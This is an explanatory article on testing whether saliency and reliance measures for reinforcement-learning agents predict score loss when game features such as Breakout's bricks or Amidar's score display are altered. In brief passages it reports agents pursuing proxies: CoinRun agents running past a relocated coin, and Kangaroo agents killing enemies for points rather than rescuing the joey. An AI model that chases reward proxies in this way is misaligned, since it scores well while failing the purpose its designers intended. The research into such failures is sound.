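# Does an agent's reliance on an input feature predict how badly it fails when that feature is altered?

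## The prediction and what it would take to test it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. An agent often depends on some parts of its input and makes little use of others, and its score does not show which parts it uses. Researchers can estimate this dependence in several ways. If the estimates are accurate, they should predict failure, because altering a part of the input should damage the agent's play if the agent uses that part, but not otherwise.

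In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of coloured bricks. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) reports on agents trained on the game with four learning algorithms, two of which, QR-DQN and PPO, reached similar scores of about 400. The researchers computed how much each pixel influenced each agent's network and added up the influence for each object. The bricks accounted for about 60% of the total in the QR-DQN agents and about 20% in the PPO agents, so the PPO agents used the bricks much less but did not ignore them entirely. If reliance predicts failure, recolouring the bricks while leaving the rules, ball and paddle unchanged should lower the QR-DQN agents' scores a lot and the PPO agents' scores very little. Beylier and colleagues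 observed roughly this pattern.

The result could easily have been different, because people can read unsupported explanations into maps of influence. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) describes a Breakout map with a bright patch over a gap in the brick wall. The patch does not follow the gap when it is moved sideways, which undercuts the interpretation that the agent has learned to aim at gaps. Such checks are rare. Beylier and colleagues cite the same work for the finding that experiments had verified only 7% of interpretability claims.

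Brittle agents are easy to find. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents on 15 rebuilt Atari games and then scored them, without further training, on altered versions of those games. The agents rarely did better on the altered versions. Whether anyone could have predicted which alterations would hurt which agents is a separate question, and stating it precisely requires some definitions.

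### How the agents work

At each step, an agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment returns a numerical reward and the next observation. In the Breakout set-up that *IxDRL* (2023) describes, the agent can move left, move right, fire or do nothing. It earns reward for destroyed bricks and loses one of its five lives whenever the ball gets past the paddle. Its observation is a stack of the last four frames, because a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving. The frames are shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and converted to greyscale, so in the brick test a new colour reaches the network only as a new shade of grey.

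An episode is one play of the game from start to finish, and the score is the sum of the rewards collected during it. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. In all the Atari agents here, the policy uses a neural network, and training adjusts that network to increase the rewards.

DQN (deep Q-network) and QR-DQN are value-based algorithms. The network estimates, for every available action, how much reward will follow if the agent takes it, and the policy is simply to pick the action with the highest estimate. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the underlying update, called Q-learning:

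Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here Q(s, a) is the current estimate for action a in situation s, r is the reward received, and s′ is the next situation. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better estimate that uses the reward just received, and α sets how much of that gap each update corrects. DQN estimates the average return for each action, while QR-DQN estimates the distribution of possible returns. Both algorithms keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience that they learn from repeatedly.

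A2C and PPO are policy-gradient algorithms. Their networks output action probabilities directly, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. A second output of the same network, the critic, estimates this expected value, but the agents do not choose actions by comparing those estimates. They learn from recent play and then discard it. Beylier and colleagues gave all four algorithms the same network up to the output layer, so the difference in how much the agents used the bricks came from the learning rule and its settings.

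### Features, reliance and brittleness

A feature is a nameable part or property of the input: the ball, the bricks' colour, a robot's joint sensor, a written instruction. An agent that plays from pixels does not receive a list of features, so someone has to decide which pixels make up "the bricks". They also have to distinguish the object from its properties, since an agent could rely heavily on where the bricks are but not on their colour.

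Reliance is how much the agent's choices depend on a feature, and the term means little unless the measure is specified. The Breakout percentages are attention shares, meaning the fraction of total influence that falls on one object. They come from a saliency map, which scores each input element by its influence on the network's output. (This is unrelated to the attention mechanism in language models.) Such maps can mislead if read too literally. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) examined a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. In a typical frame with the ball approaching, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle but barely registered the ball. This does not show that the agent could play without the ball. The paper's explanation is that the ball moves predictably, so the agent has little need of it in any single frame.

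One also cannot work out which feature an agent relies on by thinking about the task. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it relied more on colour than on shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach objects with a fixed shape and colour, tested them on pairs of objects, and found that they usually relied more on shape. In both studies, either feature alone would have been enough to succeed in training.

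A perturbation is an alteration of the input or the environment that the experimenter makes after training has ended. *HackAtari* (2024), a toolkit for altering Atari games, can turn the Breakout paddle, all the bricks or a single row of bricks black, white, red, blue or green, and it can also make the ball drift or add gravity. The agent gets no chance to adapt. Brittleness is the performance it then loses, and robustness is the absence of such a loss. The simplest way to put a number on it is the relative change:

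relative change = (altered score − original score) / original score

An agent that goes from 400 points to 40 has a relative change of −0.9. Zero means the alteration made no difference, and +1 means the score doubled. In Breakout the worst possible value is −1, because scores cannot go below zero. Pong scores can be negative, so the relative change can fall below −1. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* that a PPO agent's Pong score fell from 21 to about −4 when they changed the opponent's behaviour, a relative change of roughly −1.2.

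Dividing by the original score also hides how high that score was. A fall from 200 to 20 gives −0.9 as well. Beylier and colleagues' DQN agents levelled off at about 200 points, so if they prove more brittle than the PPO agents, they may just have been worse players. It is fairer to compare QR-DQN with PPO, or with A2C, which also reached about 400.

### Two predictions in one

The prediction is that altering a feature will lower the scores of agents that rely on it and will not lower the scores of agents that don't. People tend to state these two claims together, but neither implies the other.

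An agent that relies on an object does not always fail when that object is altered. The experimenter may have changed a property the agent never used, such as the colour of bricks when the agent tracks only their positions. Or the change may leave the agent's input close enough to what it saw in training. When Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues turned all the Breakout bricks red, their DQN agent's score rose from 177 to 277. They did not measure how much that agent relied on the bricks, so the result does not refute the prediction, but anyone who applied it on the assumption that DQN agents always rely on bricks would have wrongly expected the score to fall.

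Agents that ignore a feature can also fail when it is altered. The clearest example is CoinRun, a platform game whose only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved it to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles as well as before, but they ran past the coin to the end of the level because they had learned to go right. They barely used the coin's position, collecting the coin only a little more often than a policy that could not see it would have by accident, yet they often missed the reward when the coin was moved. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result.

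CoinRun is even stronger evidence against the prediction. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at getting it wherever it was. These agents had learned to pursue the coin, so they relied on it more than agents trained without random placement, yet moving it hurt them less. For this pair of agents and this alteration, the result is the opposite of the one predicted. Breakout avoids this problem because a brick's colour has no bearing on where the points are, whereas in CoinRun the points are wherever the coin is.

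An agent that ignores a feature may also fail when it is altered because the new screen is off-distribution, meaning unlike any the agent met in training. A network that responded weakly to the bricks in their usual shades could respond strongly to a shade it has never received. In that case, low reliance measured on ordinary frames would be a poor predictor of how badly the agent fails.

### Changed actions, lower scores, missed purposes

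"The alteration hurt the agent" can mean that its actions changed, that its score fell, or that it failed at what its designers wanted. Establishing one of these does not establish the others.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish actions from outcomes using the example of a self-driving car that follows road signs. At the first junction the sign points right and the car turns right, but a left turn leads to the destination by a route of the same length. The sign therefore influences what the car does but not how far it drives. If the sign is altered, the car may well turn left, but its trip will be no longer. In their earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), they point out that a standard way of dividing credit among features, when applied to a policy, explains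 the agent's decisions but not its performance. Saliency maps also describe what goes on in the network, while the prediction is about the score. Depending on the game, a changed action may lower the score severely or not at all. CoinRun shows the converse, since the score fell there while the agents kept doing what they had always done.

An agent's score also doesn't always show whether it is pursuing the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues distinguish an agent that loses its skill in a new setting from one that keeps its skill but pursues the wrong goal, which they call goal misgeneralisation. Both can get the same score. The second kind of failure can follow a consistent pattern. Brown and Young gave each object a single number for how strongly an agent favoured it. In about 90% of held-out pairs, none of which had occurred in training, those numbers correctly predicted which object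 the agent would reach more often. An agent can also score well while missing the purpose of the task. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother trying to reach her joey, but Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that trained agents prioritise killing enemies, which also earns points, over the rescue.

The prediction usually concerns the middle claim, the one about the score. The score is the easiest to measure, and when a wall of bricks is recoloured, it is probably a fair proxy for the purpose.

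### The four cells of the test

If a QR-DQN agent collapses when the bricks change colour, its reliance on the bricks is only one possible explanation. The recoloured game may be harder for every agent, or this agent may collapse at any change to the screen. Ruling these out takes a second agent and a second alteration. The second agent plays about as well but makes little use of the bricks. The second alteration is a control perturbation, a comparable change to something neither agent is thought to use. Beylier and colleagues recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover about as many pixels as the bricks. The brick change is called the target perturbation for both agents, including the one that makes little use of the bricks.

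| | Target altered (bricks) | Control altered (score display and wall) |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent uses the bricks** (QR-DQN) | Large loss | Little or no loss |
| **Agent makes little use of the bricks** (PPO) | Little or no loss | Little or no loss |

The lower left cell controls for the possibility that the new colours make the game harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues addressed the same possibility differently, by having people play 15 altered games. Human scores rose sharply on 11 of them, while deep agents' scores fell on most. The upper right cell controls for general fragility. If the lower right cell shows a large loss, the control was a bad choice or the alteration broke something in the game.

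Only the upper left cell tests whether agents that use a feature degrade when it is altered. The other three test whether agents that ignore a feature stay robust, because even the QR-DQN agent ignores the score display. The four results can be combined into a single number by subtracting each agent's relative change under the control from its relative change under the target alteration, then finding the gap between the two differences. With invented figures, if the first agent changes by −0.90 under the target alteration and −0.05 under the control, and the second by −0.10 and 0, the differences are −0.85 and −0.10. The first agent then has an extra loss of 0.75 associated with using the bricks.

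The experimenter has to assign agents to rows before looking at any scores with the feature altered, using a measure of reliance that does not already include the performance loss being predicted. Some measures do include it. *BXRL* (2026) describes one that scores a feature by how much of an agent's performance comes from observing it. If agents are assigned to rows by that measure, a large loss in the upper left cell is close to true by definition.

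## Measuring how much an agent relies on a feature

To assign agents to the rows of that test, a researcher must measure how much each one relies on the bricks. One way is to calculate how strongly each pixel in some ordinary frames affects what the network computes. Another is to alter the bricks and record how much the agent's performance drops, but that drop is what the test is supposed to predict.

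### Gradients, blurs and relevance

Gradient saliency is the simplest kind of saliency map. Take one output y of the network, such as DQN's estimate for moving left, and calculate how fast it changes as pixel xᵢ gets slightly brighter while every other pixel stays the same:

Sᵢ = ∂y / ∂xᵢ

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, illustrate gradient-based scoring with a model that computes only y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient is (w₁, w₂), so the input with the larger weight gets the larger score. In a deep network, the gradient differs from frame to frame and describes only the effect of tiny changes. If an output has levelled off at a pixel's current brightness, the gradient there is close to zero even if blacking out the pixel would change the output a lot. This limitation matters here because recolouring a wall of bricks is not a tiny change. *Visualizing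 and Understanding Atari Agents* adds that nudging a frame in the direction of the gradient tends to produce an image that the game would never draw.

Gradient maps are also noisy. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by adding random static to the frame, computing the gradient, and averaging over N repetitions:

S = (1/N) Σₙ ∂y/∂x, evaluated at x + gₙ

Each gₙ is noise drawn separately from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Beylier and colleagues used 20 draws with σ = 0.1.

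The blur method of *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* makes larger changes. For a location (i, j), it blends the current frame I with a blurred copy A:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

M is a mask of numbers between 0 and 1 that peaks at (i, j) and fades with distance, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. In the result, only the area around (i, j) is out of focus. The network then processes both versions, and the saliency of the location is the size of the change:

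S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here π(I) is the list of raw action scores, before the network converts them into probabilities. The double bars mean squaring the change in each action's score and adding up the squares. The researchers made this calculation at every fifth pixel and interpolated the rest. They preferred a blur to a grey square because a square introduces new edges and a new colour, whereas a blur mostly makes the ball's position less certain. They blurred only the latest frame, and their agents had a memory of earlier ones. That helps explain the Pong map in which the ball barely registered, since an agent with a memory of the ball's recent position loses little when one frame is blurred.

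Because this formula adds up changes over all the actions, it can highlight things that have no bearing on the action the agent actually takes. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, give an example from chess. The engine Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps two black pieces. White's queen has no part in the tactic, but removing it makes every white move worse, so the formula marks the queen as salient. Their alternative, SARFA, first converts the values of the moves into relative preferences that sum to 1. Let Δp be how far removing a piece lowers the preference for the chosen move, and let D be how much it reshuffles the preferences among the other moves (a Kullback–Leibler divergence). Then:

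K = 1 / (1 + D)  and  S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

A piece scores highly only if removing it lowers the value of the chosen move more than that of other moves and barely changes how those other moves rank. The queen gets a low Δp because removing it lowers the value of every move about equally.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the main method behind the brick percentages, doesn't alter the frame at all. It starts from the network's output and works backwards, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, write the rule as:

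Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j in the next layer, typically i's activation times the weight of the connection. Nothing gets lost on the way, so the pixel scores add up to the output. LRP therefore splits up the output itself, while a gradient describes how the output would vary.

Contributions can be negative, and versions of LRP differ in how they treat them. For Atari, Beylier and colleagues used the version with α = 1 and β = 0, which drops negative contributions. Suppose a neuron has relevance 8 and its three inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2. The inputs then receive relevance of 6, 2 and 0. For the layer nearest the pixels, Beylier and colleagues used another rule, which divides relevance in proportion to squared weights.

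### From pixels to an attention share

A heatmap of 84 by 84 pixels is hard to compare across agents, so Beylier and colleagues reduced it to one number per object. The network's last hidden layer has 512 neurons. A first LRP pass, from the output back to that layer, gives each neuron a relevance. They kept the smallest set of neurons that together carried at least 90% of the total, which saves computing time and removes some noise. A second pass starts from one of these neurons at a time, with its relevance set to 1, and goes back to the pixels. They then added up the pixel scores within each labelled object, weighted each neuron's result by its relevance from the first pass, summed over the neurons, and averaged over 50 images:

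h(object) = (1/50) Σ over images Σ over neurons k [Rₖ × Rₖ(object)]

Rₖ is the neuron's relevance to the output, and Rₖ(object) is the part of the neuron's own map that falls on the object.

In an invented example for a single image, the hidden layer has only four neurons, with relevances of 50, 30, 12 and 8. The first three add up to 92 out of 100, which passes the 90% mark, so the fourth drops out. For simplicity, no relevance falls on the background.

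| Neuron | Relevance | Ball | Paddle | Bricks | Score display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| B | 30 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 12 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Weighted sum | 92 | 26.2 | 15.2 | 41.4 | 9.2 |

The figure for the bricks is 50 × 0.6 + 30 × 0.1 + 12 × 0.7 = 41.4. Dividing by 92 gives the bricks an attention share of 45%, compared with about 28% for the ball, 17% for the paddle and 10% for the score display.

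The shares sum to 100%, so the bricks can have a large influence and still get a low share if the ball has an even larger influence. The shares also normally leave out the background. When Beylier and colleagues included it, in a Pong game they built, the gradient, SmoothGrad and blur methods each put more than 60% of their saliency there. LRP put more on the objects than the others did, which is one reason they preferred it.

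Summing relevance over pixels favours large objects. If the bricks in the example cover 1,000 pixels and the ball covers 10, the ball has the smaller share of the relevance but about 63 times as much per pixel. When Lapuschkin and colleagues tracked a Breakout agent's use of the ball, paddle and tunnel through training, they avoided this bias by dividing the mean relevance of an object's pixels by the mean over the whole frame. I don't think either choice is simply correct, because the sum is closer to how much the whole wall matters and the mean to how much any given part of it does.

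The shares also depend on the images used to measure them. Beylier and colleagues collected 50 images from ten untrained and ten trained A2C agents and used the same set for all four algorithms. Each image had to contain every labelled object, with no overlaps. Because the images were the same, any difference between two agents' shares must come from their networks, but the QR-DQN agents' shares describe their response to screens that A2C agents reached. In Breakout, generating new images at each measurement changed some of the value-based agents' shares partway through training, but these agents still relied on the bricks at the end.

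### Measuring reliance by the damage

Statisticians often measure reliance by spoiling a feature and seeing how much worse the predictions get. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the model reliance of a prediction model on a feature as:

MR = (expected loss with the feature scrambled) / (expected loss with the feature intact)

Loss here means prediction error. Scrambling a feature means giving each case the feature's value from another case chosen at random. Each value is still realistic on its own but carries no information about the right answer. An MR of 1 means scrambling leaves the loss unchanged, and an MR of 2 means it doubles the loss. MR can fall below 1, for example when a model predicts better outcomes from a feature that actually signals worse ones.

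Fisher and colleagues also show why a model's good score doesn't indicate how much it relies on a feature. They take every model of a given type whose loss is within a small margin of a reference model's, and find the lowest and highest MR among them. If the range is wide, models can perform about equally well while relying on the feature very differently. QR-DQN and PPO seem to be an example of this in Breakout, but nobody has computed the range for them, and Fisher and colleagues note that computing it for neural networks is an open problem.

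Model reliance is hard to apply directly to game agents. A prediction model gets a fixed set of cases, but an agent's actions determine which frames it receives next, so one early mistake can change all the later frames. Scrambling can also create impossible screens. For example, pasting the brick wall from one Breakout frame into another could leave the ball inside a brick.

In small discrete worlds, researchers can check altered states one by one instead of relying on statistical estimates. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) describes each state as a list of factors, such as the agent's position, the direction it faces and the position of the goal. Two states are neighbours if they differ by one step in one factor. Starting from a given state, the algorithm looks up the agent's action in every neighbouring state and continues only from states where the action is the same. The connected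 set of states with the same action is the robustness region. The nearest states with a different action are the minimal counterfactuals, which show which factors the decision depends on.

Elashkin and Grumberg tried this on MiniGrid, a world of small grid mazes. Their PPO agent moved forward in one state and would have done the same throughout a region of 16 states. It also moved forward in another state, but the region there contained only 2 states, so almost any one-step change would have made it turn instead. They call the second decision brittle. In the terms used here it is sensitive, because changing the action does not necessarily reduce the agent's reward.

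Their taxi-driving agent shows that a small region can reflect precision as well as fragility. When the fully trained agent was driving towards a passenger, its action stayed the same over a region of 125 states. When it was picking one up, the region had only 3 states, which differed only in the passenger's destination. A good driver should behave this way, because the destination is irrelevant to the pickup, while moving the taxi one square away makes the pickup impossible. An untrained agent in the same position had a larger region of 9 states, but its action was to drive into a wall.

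STACHE is about as good as a measure can be for this kind of question, because it queries the actual policy without approximation. But it needs a short list of meaningful factors, and the search grows with the size of the region. Breakout played from pixels has no such list, and the space to search is large.

### Why the measure has to be independent of the damage

A measure of reliance can include the very loss it is meant to predict, and this is easy to miss when the measure has a technical name. Subtract 1 from model reliance, and the result is the relative change in loss:

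MR − 1 = (scrambled loss − original loss) / original loss

This is the formula for the relative change in score, with loss in place of score. If the scrambling used to measure reliance is the same as the alteration used in the test, the prediction is guaranteed to hold because both measure the effect of the same change.

The prediction is informative if the two alterations differ. For example, one could measure reliance by scrambling the positions of the bricks, then test the prediction by recolouring them. A correlation between the two drops in performance would be a real finding, but it would be ambiguous, because an agent that fails on any unfamiliar screen would do badly both times without relying on the bricks in particular.

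Saliency methods also differ in how independent they are. Blurring part of a frame is itself an alteration, and *Exploratory Not Explanatory* argues that saliency maps generally rest on interventions the game could not have produced, and that the network's response to them may not be meaningful. Still, the blur method measures changes in the network's output on single frames, not points lost over a whole game, so it could easily fail to predict the score. Gradients involve only infinitesimal changes, and LRP uses only the original frame, so on this criterion they are the best choices for assigning agents to rows. They may be poor measures of reliance for other reasons, though, in which case their independence would not make them useful.

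### Checking a saliency measure

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* surveyed 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims using saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. All 46 claims treated the highlighted areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned. Only 3 came with further experimental evidence, which is the source of the 7% figure for verified claims. One of the 3 relied on more saliency maps from additional runs of the game, while the other two involved manipulating the input to see how the agent responded. None of the 21 claims based on gradients had any such evidence.

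The most direct check is to build an agent whose reliance is already known. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* does this with planted hints. The researchers encoded a strong expert agent's most probable action in a few pixels at the top of every frame, then trained new agents to imitate the expert. These agents could read the answer from the pixels. They trained a control group the same way, but with random pixels in place of the hints. After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the groups apart by watching them play. The blur maps clearly distinguished the groups in all three games tested.

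This is good evidence that the blur method can detect heavy reliance on a cue, but it is an easy case. The hint was in a fixed place, far from the action, and gave the whole answer, while bricks are spread over a large area and are useful only in combination with the ball. The agents also learned by imitation instead of trial and error. The experiment tested whether the maps could be used to distinguish use from non-use, a coarser distinction than 60% from 20%.

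Lapuschkin and colleagues found a similar case by accident. LRP maps for an image classifier (not a neural network) highlighted a source tag that appeared in the corner of about a fifth of the horse photographs. Without the tag, the classifier no longer recognised those pictures as horses, and adding the tag to a picture of a car made it classify the car as a horse.

Maps can also be checked without a known correct answer. If a map describes what a network has learned, replacing the learned weights with random ones should change the map. Adebayo and colleagues did this to image classifiers, one layer at a time from the output backwards. Gradient maps changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients along the way, barely changed even when most of the network was random. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no training.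 The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels, and gradient and SmoothGrad maps again changed substantially.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found in *When Explanations Lie* that randomising a network's later layers barely changes the maps produced by several versions of LRP, including the α = 1, β = 0 version that Beylier and colleagues used on Atari. When negative contributions are left out, each backward step multiplies by a matrix with no negative entries. The product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns any starting point into the same map, up to scale. In a large image classifier, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were nearly identical. Even in a small network with six layers, maps from different random starting points had a median cosine similarity above 0.999999, where 1 means identical up to scale.

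Beylier and colleagues kept their images fixed during training and the attention shares still changed a great deal, so the maps clearly depend on some of the network's weights. Their Atari network is also slightly shallower than the one with six layers, and Sixt and colleagues did not test it. But LRP may hardly register the output layer, which turns the network's internal features into a choice of action. The replications with other methods don't help here, because Beylier and colleagues computed the gradient, SmoothGrad and blur maps for the last hidden layer, leaving out the output layer. In PPO and A2C, the critic and the policy share that hidden layer. The attention share is therefore probably closer to a measure of what the network represents than of what decides its actions.

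That difference could matter for bricks. A value-based network has to estimate how many points remain to be won, and the bricks still standing are a fair guide to that. But if they raise or lower the estimate equally for every action, they don't change which action the agent chooses. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, found a similar pattern with the score display. None of the maps they looked at from SARFA, the method designed to isolate the chosen action, highlighted the display, while the other methods they tested regularly did.

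A failed randomisation check is a reason to suspect the brick percentages, but it doesn't prove they are wrong. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a theory of how methods like LRP can be insensitive to randomised weights and still highlight regions that matter when covered. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome of the check depends on the images and the task. Even Guided Backpropagation passed on images constructed with several objects, only one of which determined the label.

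Huber and colleagues ran the randomisation check on Atari DQN agents. The blur method's maps depended only weakly on the output layer. The dependence rose sharply when they replaced the method's sum over all actions with the value of the chosen action, which supports Puri and colleagues' criticism of the sum. They also tested whether the highlighted pixels were the influential ones. Starting from a completely obscured frame, they uncovered 84 pixels at a time, most salient first, and recorded how quickly the network's output for its original action recovered. No method was consistently best. Methods that make their maps by blacking out parts of the frame did well when the obscured pixels were black and badly when they were random noise. In one version of the test with noise, random maps beat every real method on two of the four games, until the researchers changed the kind of perturbation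 used to make the maps.

A saliency map made by perturbing the input measures sensitivity to that perturbation. In the brick test, high blur saliency on the bricks is therefore better evidence of how the agent will respond to blurred bricks than of how it will respond to bricks of a different colour.

A measurement of reliance is somewhat more credible when different methods agree. All four of Beylier and colleagues' methods measured a strong preference for the bricks in the DQN and QR-DQN agents. SmoothGrad also raised the bricks' share of saliency in PPO and A2C agents, possibly because it spreads saliency from the ball and score display onto the bricks. In the custom Pong game with two balls, the methods agreed on which ball mattered more to which agents but disagreed about the score display. Agreement can't reveal an error that the methods share, such as a badly drawn label or the missing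 output layer.

The labels are a source of error. In a simulated driving task, Beylier and colleagues deliberately corrupted the labels and measured how much one agent's profile changed. Deleting an object from the labels changed the profile most when there were a few large objects, while swapping labels had the largest effect when there were many tiny parts. The number of images mattered less, and the overall pattern held even with small sets of images.

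Object size is harder to deal with. Doubling the size of the ball in custom Pong raised its share even in a network that had not yet learned anything, so that increase can only come from the measurement. Other changes in the shares seem to be real. A faster ball doesn't change how any object looks, but agents trained with one had a larger share on their own paddle, presumably because they had less time to get it into position. The safest comparison is therefore between two agents on the same object in the same images, because size and labelling then affect both agents alike. Ranking the bricks against the ball within one agent is less safe, because size and labelling can affect the two objects differently.

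## Altering the feature and measuring the damage

After measuring how much each agent relies on a feature, the experimenter alters the feature and records how far each agent's performance falls. There are many ways to alter a feature, and each leaves some of its properties intact.

| Alteration | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Recolour | All the cars in Freeway turn black | Positions and movement |
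| Blur | Part of the latest Pong frame goes out of focus | Earlier frames, rough position |
| Hide | The opponent's paddle in Pong disappears | The ball and the agent's own paddle |
| Freeze | The cars in Freeway stop | Shape and colour |
| Randomise | The score display in Amidar shows random numbers | Place and style of the display |
| Move | The shields in Space Invaders shift by a few pixels | Shape and colour |
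| Break a correlation | The Pong opponent stops following the ball | Appearance of everything on the screen |

The choice of alteration matters even for a single object. Blüml and colleagues tested PPO agents on simplified games. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, the agents scored 31. Turning the cars black lowered the score to 25. Stopping the cars lowered it to about 8, although this made crossing trivial. Stopping them at the edge instead raised it to 39. The effect therefore depends on how the cars are altered, so reliance on the cars alone could not predict it.

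### Pixels, game state and meaning

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* sorts alterations into three classes. A distortion changes the pixels but not the state of the game. The standard example is adversarial noise, which is too faint for a person to notice but changes the network's output. Blurring part of a frame is usually a distortion too. A semantics-preserving alteration changes the state of the game, and therefore the pixels, but keeps the concept under study. For example, a gap in the wall in Breakout is still a gap after the experimenter reflects the screen from left to right. A "fat-hand" alteration changes other relevant things along with its intended target. For example, teleporting the player's character also changes its distance from every enemy.

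The same edit can belong to different classes depending on the question. Sliding the Breakout wall sideways preserves the gap but changes its position relative to the ball and paddle. That change is harmless when testing whether the agent recognises gaps, but not when testing whether it can aim at a gap from a given distance.

Fat-hand alterations are easy to make by accident. Blüml and colleagues' simplified Kangaroo has no monkeys or falling coconuts, which makes the game safer but also removes the points players earn by punching monkeys. The PPO agents' score fell from 13,525 to 0, partly because those points were no longer available. The missing points can't explain the whole drop, since human players' scores rose from 460 to 2,431 on the same version.

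### Editing the picture or editing the game

The simplest way to alter a feature is to change the pixels in each frame before the agent receives it. *HackAtari* includes a tool for swapping colours this way, which works on any Atari game but is slow. Pixel editing is adequate for colour, because the game's rules don't depend on it, but it is less suitable for position. If the experimenter paints the ball ten pixels to the left, the game still calculates bounces from the ball's true position, so the agent sees the ball bounce without touching anything.

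The alternative is to change the values that the game stores and let it draw the next frame. In *Toybox*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) rebuilt Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders so that a researcher can pause a game, export and edit its state, and resume play. The drawback is that these games are copies. The original source code is not available, and the researchers could not match the originals frame by frame, so they trained ten agents with each of three algorithms and checked that scores and rankings were similar in the copies and the originals. Their Space Invaders has only the first level, so its scores were not comparable.

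HackAtari keeps the original games and edits their memory while they run. In Freeway, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to 0 turns the cars black. Changing behaviour takes more work. To stop the Pong opponent from following the ball, the program checks the ball's direction and, whenever the ball is heading for the agent, puts the opponent's paddle back where it was.

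A game can also undo an edit. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in cells 21 and 50, but it overwrites cell 50 at every step, so only a change to cell 21 has any effect. Tosch and colleagues describe a similar problem in Amidar, where the enemies seem to follow a fixed table of positions. If the experimenter moves an enemy, it jumps back as soon as the game reads the next entry. Experimenters should therefore check that the alteration lasted before interpreting an unchanged score as robustness.

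### The displayed score in Amidar

An experiment in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* provides the best evidence that the type of alteration matters. In the game Amidar, the player walks along a grid of passages, earning points for each new stretch and avoiding enemies. Saliency maps for an A2C agent often highlighted the score display as strongly as the player's character. The agent might have learned to associate a rising score with reward or, since the game is deterministic, to use the score to look up its next move.

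The researchers altered the displayed number in four ways, none of which changed the points the agent actually earned:

- **Reset:** the display went back to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- **Random:** every 5 to 20 steps, the display changed to a random number between 1 and 200.
- **Fixed:** the display showed one number between 0 and 200 for the whole game.
- **Countdown:** the display started at 3,000 and fell by 1 to 20 at every step.

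They recorded the reward and the average saliency in a small box around the display over the first 1,000 steps of play, averaging the results over 50 samples. Saliency followed almost the same course whatever the display showed, but reward departed from normal under all four alterations, usually because the agent died early. The serious damage came from the reset and random displays, in which the numbers were out of order. The agent performed better with the countdown, even though the number was moving in the wrong direction.

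The researchers then correlated the change in saliency with the change in reward. For maps made by masking whole objects, the correlations ranged from 0.041 for the fixed display to 0.274 for the reset display. Even at the largest correlation, the change in saliency accounted for less than 8% of the variation in the change in reward. With the blur method, all four correlations were slightly negative.

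The paper's text describes all but one of the object-map correlations as statistically insignificant, but in its table of results only the fixed display has a p-value above the usual threshold. The relationship is therefore weak but not clearly absent. Some of it may also be an artefact, because when an agent died early, the researchers set its saliency to zero for the remaining steps and froze its reward, which lowered both.

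This agent probably depended more on the number changing in an orderly way than on its value. However, the two harmful displays also made sudden jumps, so the jumps themselves may have been the problem. An experimenter who tried only the fixed display might have concluded that the score hardly mattered, while one who tried only the random display would have concluded that it mattered a lot. The saliency maps were similar in both cases, so they could not have shown which conclusion was right.

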